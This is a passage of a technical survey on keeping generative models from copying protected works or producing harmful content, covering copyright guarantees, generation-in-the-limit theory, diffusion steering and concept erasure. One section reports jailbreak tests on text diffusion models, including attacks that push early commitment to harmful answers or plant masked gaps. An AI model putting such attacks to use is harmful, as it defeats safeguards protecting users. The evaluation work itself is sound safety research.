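The definition compares two versions of a user's whole session with a model. In the real version, the developer trained the model on the full dataset. In the clean-room version, the developer first removed a copyrighted work and everything derived from it. Let β be a limit on the user's chance of copying in the clean-room version, whichever work the developer removes. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who stays within β has at most a chance κ of copying in the real version. Because the definition covers the whole session, it also covers a user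 who asks thousands of questions or describes a work's ideas.

A training method can meet this definition through differential privacy, a limit on how much any single training item can affect the result. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item and any set S of possible results,

Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

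Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights during training and adding random noise. The limit applies to the trained model, and so to anything a user later does with it. Asking more questions can't extract more than the limit allows, whereas near access-freeness allows each new output to leak more.

Cohen's theorem also requires what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item derives from any one copyrighted work. It could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both. Removing a work and its derivatives then removes at most one item, so differential privacy limits the chance of copying that work to e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works behind the dataset, plus β for works that had no influence on it, gives

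κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. With a β of one in a billion, the first term is about 0.003% for 10,000 works and ε = 1, and about 3% for 200,000 works and ε = 5. With 200,000 works and ε = 5, a β of one in a million would make the term larger than 1 and therefore meaningless. The second term also matters, because the δ = 0.00001 that Saha and colleagues use in their experiments would add 10 percentage points for 10,000 works.

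Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. That leaves fine-tuning, where the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, not what the original model had already learned. Nobody can check a user's β either, not even the user. Cohen thinks people can keep it low, since writers are original every day despite constant exposure to other people's work.

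Differential privacy limits the influence of every training item, including the harmless ones, so a model largely loses anything it could learn from only one item. Saha and colleagues measured some of the loss in quality. At ε = 5, an automatic score for image quality fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on pictures of Pokémon and from 0.65 to 0.59 on general pictures from the web. An AI judge's ratings of fluency hardly changed for mathematical abstracts but fell from 3.86 to 3.58 for stories. Both attacks became much less successful, even at ε = 50, where the theorem gives no useful guarantee because e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹.

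They also scored text by how poorly another language model predicted it, and counted lower scores as better. Private training reduced this score from 6.3 to 2.5 for mathematical abstracts. This result deserves more suspicion than it received, because although the drop could mean clearer writing, a model that repeated the same safe phrases would get the same result. None of the scores in their comparison directly measured variety among the outputs.

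### Whether an output relies on a work

A model can imitate a novelist's style without reproducing any of the novelist's sentences. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a test for such cases: regardless of resemblance, an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data.

In one model, each work is a point in space, and a generator is a rule that turns a collection of points into a larger set of possible outputs. For example, if works lie along a line and the generator can produce anything between two of them, works at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 let it produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it could only reach 3, and without the work at 0, it could not go below 1. The outputs from 1 to 3 do not rely on any single work, so they are permissible. Outputs below 1 infringe on the work at 0, and outputs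 above 3 infringe on the work at 10.

Under this test, an output at 6 infringes because it relies on the existing work at 10, even though it is far from every existing work. The test permits an exact copy of the work at 2, because the neighbouring works would have been enough to produce it. A songwriter whose song closely resembles many others would therefore get no protection from the test, even against an exact copy. For this reason, Liang and Lu propose it as a supplement to existing copyright law.

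The test also becomes weaker as outputs enter the training data. If someone publishes an infringing output at 9 and the next model trains on it, the permissible range grows from 1–3 to 1–9. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection always enlarges the permissible set.

The effect of the constraint as a collection grows depends on how unusual new works tend to be. If extreme works are very rare, as in a bell curve, almost everything a model can generate eventually becomes permissible, because the model can reach it in several ways. If new works sometimes lie far outside everything before them, a large share of the possible outputs can still depend on a single work, however big the collection. By this reasoning, the constraint would narrow the range of outputs only slightly in genre fiction and more in avant-garde art.

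The theorem requires that a model either can or cannot generate a given output. Most language models give every text some probability, however small, so they could generate any text even without training on a particular work. A usable version would need a threshold for how probable an output must be to count as one the model can generate. It would then resemble near access-freeness, which compares probabilities with and without the work. Retraining without each disputed work would also be too expensive, so Liang and Lu suggest checking instead whether other models that were never trained on the work produce similar outputs.

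Reliance on any one source is the wrong test for dangerous documents, because instructions for a weapon are just as harmful if a model can assemble them from several sources.

### Generation in the limit

The guarantees so far protect particular works. In a separate body of theory, researchers study how a program can learn what it may produce and how much of that range it can cover without mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan began this work in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) with a game they adapted from 1960s research on how children and machines could learn a grammar.

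An adversary secretly picks a language K from a numbered list of candidates, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as the set of grammatical sentences, true statements or permitted songs. At each step, the adversary reveals a string from K, and it must eventually reveal every string in K. The generator then outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and gets no feedback on whether the output was correct. The generator wins if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to K.

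Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose members fit into a numbered list. This covers every set of rules that people could write down in finite texts. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Look at the first t candidates at step t, and rule out those that lack a revealed string.
2. Call a remaining candidate critical if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate above it in the list.
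3. Output an unrevealed string from the last critical candidate.

This works because the algorithm eventually rules out every candidate above K in the list that does not contain all of K, when the adversary reveals a string that the candidate lacks. Once those candidates are gone, K is critical, and every critical candidate below it lies inside K. The last critical candidate is therefore K or a part of K, so all its strings are valid. The full algorithm compares finite portions of the candidates, because a computer can't check directly whether one infinite set contains another.

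The generator succeeds without ever identifying K, and its outputs may come from a small part of K. The rule against repeating revealed strings adds almost no difficulty, but it prohibits only exact repetition.

A generator that wins "in the limit" may also take arbitrarily long to do so. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, point out that it might make a million mistakes before it succeeds, or a single mistake after a million correct outputs. For a finite list of candidate rules, they give an algorithm that makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which means at most nine for 1,000 rules. Nine mistakes would be harmless if they were clumsy sentences, but dangerous if they were working recipes for a nerve agent.

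### Valid output and full breadth

A generator has full breadth if it can produce every string of K that the adversary has not yet revealed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for many collections, no generator of the usual kind can achieve both validity and full breadth. The result covers any system that writes one token at a time, including today's language models.

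These are the collections from which no algorithm can eventually name K correctly. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) calls this task identification and notes that it is possible only for restricted collections. Kalavasis and colleagues connect identification to generation. If a generator's possible outputs matched K exactly, an algorithm could identify K by checking which candidate agreed with them. Such a generator therefore can't exist when identification is impossible.

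A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the permitted outputs are either all positive whole numbers or all except one forbidden number. The generator receives only permitted examples and has to work out whether any number is forbidden and, if so, which one.

Suppose a generator could always achieve both goals. The adversary reveals numbers in order until the generator can output every number not yet revealed, as it must if all of them are permitted. The adversary then withholds one number, say 58, and reveals others. If 58 is forbidden, the generator must eventually stop producing it. Once it does, the adversary reveals 58 and starts again with another number. By repeating this forever, the adversary reveals every number, so all of them were permitted, yet the generator avoided a permitted number infinitely often. The generator fails because no finite set of permitted examples can show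 whether a missing number is forbidden or has not been revealed yet.

In this example, the generator can easily achieve validity alone by outputting, at each step t, a number larger than t that the adversary has not revealed. If 58 is forbidden, the generator never outputs it after step 58. But it also stops producing every other number up to t, so its collateral loss grows at every step.

Full breadth is a strict standard, since missing a single string counts as failure. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, instead measure the share of K that the generator covers over time. In earlier work, they proved that for every countable collection, a valid generator can cover half of K, where the share is averaged from the start of an ordered list of the strings. Half is the best possible result, because the adversary may reveal the other half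 first.

High average coverage can still leave large gaps. For example, if we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k, only about 200 of the first million disappear and the share that remains approaches 100%, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some collections, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. If similar strings lie close together, as they do in an embedding, such a region could be a whole style or subject. These are worst cases, and for collections with a simple enough structure, the guarantee of one half applies to every large region.

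Whether generation is possible can also depend on whether the collection is countable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed an uncountable collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from producing a single valid string. For other uncountable collections, generation becomes possible if the algorithm may keep making mistakes forever, provided they become ever rarer. A developer might accept such mistakes if they reproduced fragments of song lyrics, but probably not if they revealed information about weapons.

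### Negative examples and safe generation

Kalavasis and colleagues found that a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection if it is given negative examples, which are strings outside K. In the example with a forbidden number, one negative example is enough because it identifies the number.

This works in general if every possible string eventually arrives with a label of "permitted" or "forbidden". The generator always uses the first candidate in the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate listed before K disagrees with K about at least one string, and the generator rules that candidate out once the string's label arrives. Eventually the generator settles on K and can produce every string in K.

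A protected set supplies negative examples, so this result gives some support to training models against examples of what they must avoid. But the result depends on every relevant string eventually being labelled, and a developer has only a finite list. Suppose the forbidden examples are 2, 4 and 8. The underlying rule might forbid the powers of two or all even numbers. A model that avoids only the powers of two could break the second rule by producing 6, while one that avoids all even numbers obeys both rules but may lose half of its range unnecessarily. More examples can help decide between these two rules, but other rules will always fit a finite list equally well.

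Safe language generation is a variant of the game by Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026). As Kleinberg and colleagues describe it, the generator must produce strings from the target language while avoiding a harmful subset of them. Unlike the original game, this variant separates whether a string is valid from whether it is allowed. For example, a set of instructions can be grammatical and accurate but still forbidden.

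The difficulty depends on what information the generator has about the harmful subset. If a program can recognise every harmful string, and each candidate language still contains infinitely many strings once the harmful ones are removed, the original theorem is enough. The generator can delete the harmful strings from every candidate and from the adversary's examples, then play the ordinary game with what is left. If the generator has only examples of harm, the problem of the even numbers arises again. The generator can avoid everything that might be harmful, but what remains could be very small, or even empty.

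Forbidding a string also does less damage in the game than in practice. A program in the game can delete one string without affecting the others, but concepts in a neural network are entangled, so suppressing one can affect others.

### Rare cases

Both near access-freeness and differential privacy suppress what a model could learn from only one example. Feldman (2020) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such examples can be essential for accuracy. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, and depends on the data having a long tail of many kinds of case that are individually rare but common as a group.

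Suppose a classifier learns to name birds from 10,000 photographs. Half of all bird photographs show common species, and the other half are divided equally among 5,000 rare ones, so each rare species accounts for one photograph in 10,000. About 1,840 of the rare species will appear exactly once in the training set, and those species will make up about 18% of the photographs it classifies later. If it learns nothing from single examples, it has to guess the names of all those birds.

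The classifier can't memorise only the useful examples, because a single example usually gives no sign of whether its kind is merely uncommon or will never recur. Memorising a photograph does no good if it is mislabelled or so odd that nothing like it comes up again. Feldman showed that when the frequencies have a long enough tail, a classifier close to the best possible accuracy must fit most examples that are the only one of their kind, including many that turn out to be useless. Limits on memorisation, such as differential privacy, therefore do the most harm to accuracy on rare groups.

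Under Feldman's definition, a classifier memorises a photograph if it labels the photograph correctly after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. The classifier does not need to be able to reproduce the picture. A generator might likewise learn from one photograph that a species has a red crest and then draw the bird in a new pose. The theorem therefore does not prove that a generator must copy to have a wide range. Experiments with Ambient Diffusion, which trains image models partly on deliberately corrupted pictures, suggest that a generator can copy much less without losing quality.

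The argument also rests on the assumption that a rare kind has little in common with the others. If a rare bird shares most of its features with its relatives, a model can learn those features from photographs of the relatives, and losing the only photograph of the rare bird does less harm. Protecting a work in a crowded genre should therefore reduce a model's range less than protecting the only example of a style.

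## Experiments that steer image and text generation away from stored examples

Steering uses stored examples and doesn't change the model's weights, so a new example takes effect as soon as the developer adds it to the collection. Most of the experiments use diffusion models because they build an output over many steps, and the program can steer the output at many of them.

A push away from unwanted content does harm if it acts on every output equally. Koulischer and colleagues studied the negative prompt, the form of this push that most image generators offer. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" will almost certainly get a mustache, because the model handles negation badly. So the user types "a mustache" into a second box, and the program reverses the pull those words normally have. That pull is strongest when the picture is furthest from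 matching the words, so the reversed pull is strongest on pictures that have nothing to do with mustaches. Koulischer and colleagues instead multiply the push by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unfinished picture belongs to the unwanted kind. The factor is about 0.01 when p is 1%, and 9 when p is 90%.

### Sparse repellency

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use a simpler rule, which they call sparse repellency: do nothing unless the picture is heading for a protected one. They surround each protected image with a shield, a ball of radius r. They measure distances in the compressed representation in which the generator works. At each denoising step, the program does the following:

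1. It takes the network's prediction of the finished image, x̂₀. Early on, this is a blurry average of the images that could still emerge.
2. It measures the distance from x̂₀ to each protected image zₖ.
3. If a distance is less than r, it adds the smallest change that moves the prediction to the edge of that shield.
4. It carries on denoising from the corrected prediction.

The total correction is

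Δ = Σₖ max(0, r/‖x̂₀ − zₖ‖ − 1) · (x̂₀ − zₖ)

If r is 60 and the prediction lies 45 from a protected image, the bracket is 60/45 − 1, or one third. The program moves the prediction a third of 45, or 15, directly away from the protected image, so it ends up 60 away. If the distance is already 60 or more, the correction is zero.

Most steps therefore need no correction. In one set of 452 generated images, the push was usually less than 5% as large as the model's own adjustment at that step. The program was still pushing 40% of the images a fifth of the way through the process, and 21% two fifths of the way through. Early steps set the rough layout and later steps refine it, so the model produces the final details without correction.

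In the largest test, Kirchhof and colleagues protected all 1.2 million training photographs in ImageNet and generated 50,000 images with r = 60. Without steering, 7.60% of the images fell inside a shield, and the examples shown in the paper are nearly copies of training photographs. With steering, 0.16% did. Searching for nearby protected images raised the time per image from 2.4 to 13.5 seconds. A faster, less thorough search reduced the total to 4.6 seconds per image but left 1.08% of images inside a shield.

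Precision hardly changed, but recall fell from 0.242 to 0.160, a loss of about a third. Kirchhof and colleagues measured recall on ImageNet photographs outside the training set. They explain that some of these photographs lie inside the shields around training photographs, and the steered model can no longer cover them because it avoids those regions.

If that explanation is right, a radius large enough to stop near-copies also rules out some independent work, since nobody copied the unseen photographs from the protected ones. Blurry early predictions may add to the loss, because a prediction can enter a shield and trigger a push even if the finished image would have landed outside. Counting the unseen photographs inside shields would show how much of the fall each cause explains.

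The method is guaranteed to avoid protected images only if the shields around them don't overlap. Where two shields overlap, a prediction midway between the two images gets equal and opposite pushes, which cancel. Kirchhof and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in practice, even with 1.2 million shields.

The same rule can widen a model's range. Kirchhof and colleagues also shielded pictures a model had already made for the same prompt, so that each new picture had to differ from the earlier ones. In a series of 14 pictures of a dog playing with a ball, steering changed 10, and by the thirteenth it had produced a new breed of dog on a new surface. For Latent Diffusion, recall rose from 0.236 to 0.289 with almost no change in FID. For Stable Diffusion 3, the Vendi score rose by 26%, but precision fell from 0.313 to 0.211 and FID worsened from 20.1 to 35.2. The effect on variety therefore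 depends on which examples the developer stores. Shielding earlier outputs leads a model to produce kinds of images it had neglected, while shielding the training set prevents it from producing images it had learned to make.

### The safe denoiser

Sparse repellency treats each protected image as a separate obstacle. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, instead work out what the model would have predicted without the unsafe part of its training data. Their formula is

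safe prediction = D + β · (D − U)

Here D is the model's prediction of the finished image, and U is a weighted average of the unsafe examples. Each example's weight is proportional to the probability that adding noise to it would have produced the current noisy image, so the closest examples count most. β is the odds that the noisy image came from an unsafe training image rather than a safe one.

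For instance, suppose the model predicts a brightness of 0.60 for a pixel, the unsafe average is 0.90, and there is a 20% chance that the noisy image came from an unsafe example. Then β is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the safe prediction is 0.60 + 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.90) = 0.525. The formula removes the unsafe part of the original prediction, which was a blend of the safe and unsafe ones (80% of 0.525 plus 20% of 0.90 is 0.60). With a 1% chance, the prediction would fall only to 0.597.

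This is an exact identity with a perfect denoiser and the true β. But calculating β means comparing the noisy image with all the safe training data at every step, which is far too slow. In practice, the program uses only the unsafe examples. It averages the probability that each one would have produced the noisy image, then multiplies the average by a constant the developer tunes.

This shortcut discards information about safe images. Two noisy images can be equally close to the unsafe examples even though one is a hundred times more likely to have come from a safe image than an unsafe one, and the other is equally likely to have come from either. The true values of β are 0.01 and 1, but the shortcut pushes both images equally hard.

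### When forbidden and permitted images overlap

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the safe denoiser with their own method. In one test with 40 clusters of points, some permitted and some forbidden, the safe denoiser removed the forbidden clusters better than a constant push did, but it also weakened or lost permitted clusters surrounded by forbidden ones.

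The next experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs. In one task, a model trained to generate planes, cars, birds, cats and deer had to be steered to produce only planes, cars and birds. The stored examples were all animals, whose pictures differ pixel by pixel from the permitted ones, and the safe denoiser gave a usable trade-off between avoiding the stored examples and maintaining image quality.

In the reverse task, a model that drew cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses had to stop drawing cats and deer. The safe denoiser failed at this, although Wang and colleagues tried five settings for how quickly an example's weight falls with distance, a wide range of strengths and three choices of stored examples. They report that 32–41% of the outputs were wrong, with an FID between 60 and 121. In one other run, 56% were wrong.

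The paper defines a wrong output inconsistently, but these figures make sense only if cats and deer count as wrong. They are two of the five classes in the model's training data, so an unsteered model would produce them about 40% of the time. Steering removed almost none of them and spoiled the other outputs.

The cause is the position of the average U. At 32 by 32 pixels, dogs, frogs and horses look much like cats and deer, so the stored examples closest to an unfinished dog are cats and deer, and their average lies in the middle of the permitted animals. A push away from that average moves the dog in whatever direction it differs from a blend of cats and deer, which can ruin the dog without making a cat any less likely. If distant examples get less weight, the nearest cats and deer still determine U, and if they get more, U becomes an average of the whole collection, which is no more useful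 for distinguishing a dog from a cat. With planes and cars, U lies well outside the permitted region, so moving away from it separates the two groups.

This test may understate how well the safe denoiser works. The method assumes that unsafe material makes up a small part of the training data, but here it made up two fifths. Wang and colleagues also generated only 512 images per setting, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. Still, the task was possible, since pushing at a constant strength with a second model of the forbidden classes reduced wrong outputs to 2.9% at an FID of about 55.

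Wang and colleagues propose keeping only outputs that are sufficiently more likely under a model of the wanted material than under a model of the forbidden material. This requires a generator trained on the forbidden material, which a developer can build from 5,000 photographs of planes but not from a single song or portrait.

### Steering text

Text diffusion models start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, in any order. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible word at each masked position. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) applied the safe denoiser to these probabilities, using stored unsafe texts instead of unsafe images.

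The exact formula soon stops working here because it gives zero weight to any stored text that differs from even one word already filled in. The model writes its own sentences, so eventually no stored text matches. Yusuf and colleagues therefore give some weight to texts that don't match. They also average the stored texts one position at a time, which loses information about which words appear together. For example, if the collection contains "burn the flag" and "wave the knife", then while all three positions are still masked, the method discourages the harmless "wave the flag" as much as "burn the flag".

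Like Hamming distance, comparing texts by position misses the match if one extra word is added at the start of a stored text.

In the main experiment, Yusuf and colleagues gave two models the openings of toxic web texts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection and used a classifier to count unsafe continuations. They tried stored texts from that collection and two others: ToxiGen, which contains machine-written hate speech, and BeaverTails, which contains unsafe answers to questions.

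| Source of the stored texts | Unsafe outputs, MDLM | Unsafe outputs, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |

Stored texts from a different collection, ToxiGen, also reduced unsafe outputs, so the method does more than block the stored passages. For LLaDA, though, the benefit was less than half as large with ToxiGen as with texts from the same source as the prompts. Even at its best, the method left about 85% of MDLM's unsafe outputs and 75% of LLaDA's. Storing more texts didn't help in a separate run, where the share of unsafe outputs from MDLM was 31.2% with 1,000 stored texts and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that irrelevant texts dilute the weight on the relevant ones, though a difference this small could also be chance.

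On harmless prompts, steering left the outputs about as close in meaning to the reference answers as before. But it had a serious side effect on models trained to refuse harmful requests, which Yusuf and colleagues tested using 1,000 stored answers to such requests. When they gave the LLaDA chat model prompts designed to get around its safety training, steering cut its refusals from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful answers barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. In a second version of the model, refusals fell from 83.0% to 6.0%.

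It is unclear what replaced the refusals. The test detects refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so the model may have refused in other words, given harmless answers, or written nonsense that the harmfulness judge did not flag. Some of the stored answers may also have been refusals, in which case steering would have suppressed refusing directly. In any case, a constraint against harmful text almost eliminated the usual wording of a safe response, although a test that counted only harmful answers would have shown a small improvement.

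Steering worked better against one attack designed for text diffusion models, which pushes the model to commit early to a harmful answer. For the second LLaDA model, steering reduced the attack's success rate from 43.6% to 29.0%. It reduced the success rate of another attack, which plants masked gaps in a harmful text for the model to fill, only from 64.3% to 62.8%. Both results are for the best setting Yusuf and colleagues found, so they probably overstate how well steering would work on new prompts.

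Yusuf and colleagues say that their method is not a safety certificate and that it depends on how well the stored texts cover the danger. A follow-up by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), *The Tokens Strike Back*, states that the practical version has no theoretical guarantee because it only approximates β. The follow-up adds a check at each position, so the program pushes only where the model's internal activity is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones. Like the corrections by Koulischer and Wang, this check restores a comparison between forbidden and permitted content that the shortcut had left out.

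### Ambient Diffusion

Steering leaves the memorised images in the weights, and anyone who runs the model without the steering program can still get them out. Ambient Diffusion is meant to prevent memorisation during training. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a diffusion model settles a picture's overall structure while the noise is heavy and adds fine detail when little noise remains. A model that has memorised only the detail should therefore still produce new pictures.

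Their method splits training at a chosen noise level:

1. Add noise at that level to every training image once, and save the noisy copies.
2. For heavier noise, train the network only on the saved copies, with a modified objective that still teaches it to predict clean images.
3. For lighter noise, train it on the clean originals in the usual way.

The program must add noise to each photograph only once. If it added fresh noise every time it used a photograph, the network could average the noise away and recover the original. With only one noisy copy of each photograph, even a network that memorised every copy perfectly would lack the information to reconstruct the originals.

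Shah and colleagues tested this on 300 photographs of faces, few enough for an ordinary diffusion model to memorise easily. They varied the noise level and plotted FID, a measure of image quality, against memorisation. Compared with ordinary training, at least one noise level improved one of the two scores without worsening the other. Intermediate noise levels gave different balances between quality and copying. With too little or too much noise, the model behaved like an ordinary one. Shah and colleagues also report much less memorisation with no loss of image quality in other settings, including models that generate images from captions.

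This is evidence against the view that diffusion models produce good images by copying. It is also consistent with Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation. Under heavy noise, the only photograph of a rare bird looks much like photographs of other birds, so a model loses little by not memorising it. At lower noise, the rare bird is distinct again, and memorising it may help. Shah and colleagues adapt Feldman's theory to diffusion models and conclude that memorisation is essential only at low noise.

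The experiment on faces doesn't show what happens to rare kinds of picture, because all 300 images have the same sort of subject and FID can improve while a model loses its more unusual outputs. Shah and colleagues also don't prove that a heavy-noise stage that has not memorised the originals can be joined to a light-noise stage that has without producing copies. And since the light-noise stage learns fine detail from the originals, the method might not protect an artist whose work is recognisable by a texture or a way of applying paint.

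Ambient Diffusion reduces the copying of every training image, not just those in a protected set, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance who will object. But without a protected set, it can't single out a character for protection. If the character appears in thousands of training images, the model can still learn to draw it from what those images share.

### Whether distance protects against unseen variants

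A ball around a stored image covers only the variants that the distance measure treats as close to it. Kirchhof and colleagues found that their measure puts images with similar colours and composition near each other. A slightly retouched photograph would therefore probably fall inside the ball, but the same cartoon character in a new pose on a new background probably would not. The ball might also cover a harmless picture that shares the original's colours and layout. Anti-memorisation guidance, a related technique that researchers have also applied to audio, relies on a search for the nearest training example, so it can miss whatever the search misses.

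A larger radius would cover more variants, but the loss of recall on ImageNet shows that shields already include unrelated photographs at a radius meant for near-copies. The ImageNet figure of 0.16% was also measured with the same distance that controlled the steering, so it doesn't show whether the images resemble known sources in other ways.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing unseen variants when they tried to remove a whole class from a model of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They gave the safe denoiser 500 stored photographs of planes, and later of cars, and counted any plane or car as a failure, whether or not it resembled a stored one. The share of forbidden pictures fell at first but then levelled off, even at stronger settings, which also distorted the nine permitted classes. The forbidden class was only a tenth of the training data and did not overlap with the others, so the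 explanations that might excuse the results for cats and deer don't apply. The rival methods did better, but they used a model trained on the whole forbidden class, which had ten times as many photographs.

Kirchhof and colleagues suggest measuring distance in an embedding that represents what a picture shows. The shield might then cover the character in a new pose, a parody of the character, or another artist's cartoon mouse.

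## Experiments that remove named concepts from image models

Steering needs stored examples, but concept erasure usually needs only a name, such as "Snoopy" or "Van Gogh", because a text-to-image model already links the name to a kind of picture. The developer changes the model's weights so that the name no longer produces that kind of picture. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022.

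### How erasure changes the weights

At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's pull on the picture. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a copy of the model to reverse that pull. To erase horses, it trains the copy to answer the prompt "horse" with

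ε₀ − η · (ε_horse − ε₀)

where ε₀ and ε_horse are the original model's predictions for the empty prompt and for "horse", and η sets the strength. If the two predictions for one pixel are 0.50 and 0.54 and η is 1, the copy learns to predict 0.46. A negative prompt uses similar arithmetic, but ESD stores the result in the weights, so a user can't leave it out. In the experiments of Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, ESD needed 200 training steps per concept and no prompt for the concept except its name.

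UCE (Unified Concept Editing) requires no training. It edits the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. Each of these layers multiplies a word's embedding by a matrix of weights, and the result determines what the word contributes. To remove "horse", UCE calculates a new matrix that gives the word the output the empty prompt used to have and otherwise differs as little as possible from the old matrix. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so a formula gives the answer directly.

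The calculation also shows why removing one concept affects similar ones. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "horse" at (1, 0) and "donkey" at (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change to the matrix that moves the output for "horse" also moves the output for "donkey" 80% as far, because the two embeddings have a dot product of 0.8. UCE accepts a list of words whose outputs should stay the same, but someone has to anticipate that "donkey" needs to be on it.

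### The choice of replacement

An edited model still has to draw something when a user types the erased name. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the usual training objective as

‖ε′(erased) − ε(replacement)‖² + ‖ε′(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖²

where ε is the original model's prediction and ε′ is the edited model's. The first term makes the erased name produce the replacement, and the second keeps a neutral prompt working as before. Most methods use the empty prompt or a generic phrase such as "a photo" as the replacement for everything they erase.

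To find out whether this matters, Bui and colleagues built a test of 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 pictures of each concept and counted how often an image classifier included the right name in its top five guesses. They then erased one concept from each group, using seven replacements. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at erasing the concept. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best choice was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, another breed of spaniel, or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense, because turning one spaniel into another takes a smaller change than replacing a spaniel with the empty prompt.

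Bui and colleagues then developed AGE, a method that searches for a suitable replacement concept during training. They tested it on ten easily recognised classes, erasing five at a time and trying to keep the other five.

| Model | Erased classes absent | Kept classes recognisable | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
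| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

Much of the damage in this test was therefore avoidable. The table also shows that FID detects such damage poorly. UCE made the model fail on about half the pictures it was supposed to keep, but FID rose by only three points.

A close replacement is less attractive when the protected set is a copyrighted character. If an edited model generates a very similar cartoon mouse for the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it keeps its range, but the image may still be too close to Mickey. Replacing a Clumber spaniel with an English springer doesn't raise this problem because nobody owns the breed's appearance.

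### How far the damage spreads

When Bui and colleagues erased the English springer from Stable Diffusion by mapping it to the empty prompt, its score fell to zero and the scores of the four other dog breeds dropped sharply. The scores of most vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment hardly changed. The same pattern held for the other concepts they erased and for a later version of the model. Erasing one concept could hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

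The two exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small roof structures that hold church bells). Pictures of them got worse whichever concept was erased, even "Taylor Swift" or "nudity". The unedited model produced recognisable pictures of these two only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In the later version of Stable Diffusion, the exceptions were bell cotes and projectors.

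Concepts a model has barely learned may be the easiest to lose, which would make rare subjects especially vulnerable. But the scoring could also explain part of the result. A concept that starts near 100% can get noticeably worse and still be among the classifier's top five guesses, while one that starts at 60% has no such margin. The scores may therefore miss some of the damage to concepts that started near 100%.

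### Three side effects

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, SEE, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object appears in 64 prompts, either alone or with any combination of a size, a colour and a material, with three options for each. The prompts for a car, for example, range from "car" to "small red wooden car". They generated four pictures for each of the 5,056 prompts. They tested ESD, UCE and four other methods (RECE, MACE, SPM and AdvUnlearn), and checked what each picture showed using CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures.

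Erasing a concept also made models worse at drawing the concepts they were meant to keep. The unedited model drew these in about 92% of cases. After erasure, this fell to 67% for UCE and to between 53% and 58% for the other methods, as measured with CLIP. The drop was largest for concepts similar to the erased one. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, models could no longer draw a blue chair.

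The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Wang and colleagues found that models edited with ESD and UCE drew unrelated objects at 97% and 99% of the original rate. Saha and colleagues' average includes concepts closely related to the removed one as well as unrelated objects, and many of their prompts ask for two or three attributes at once, which probably makes failure more likely.

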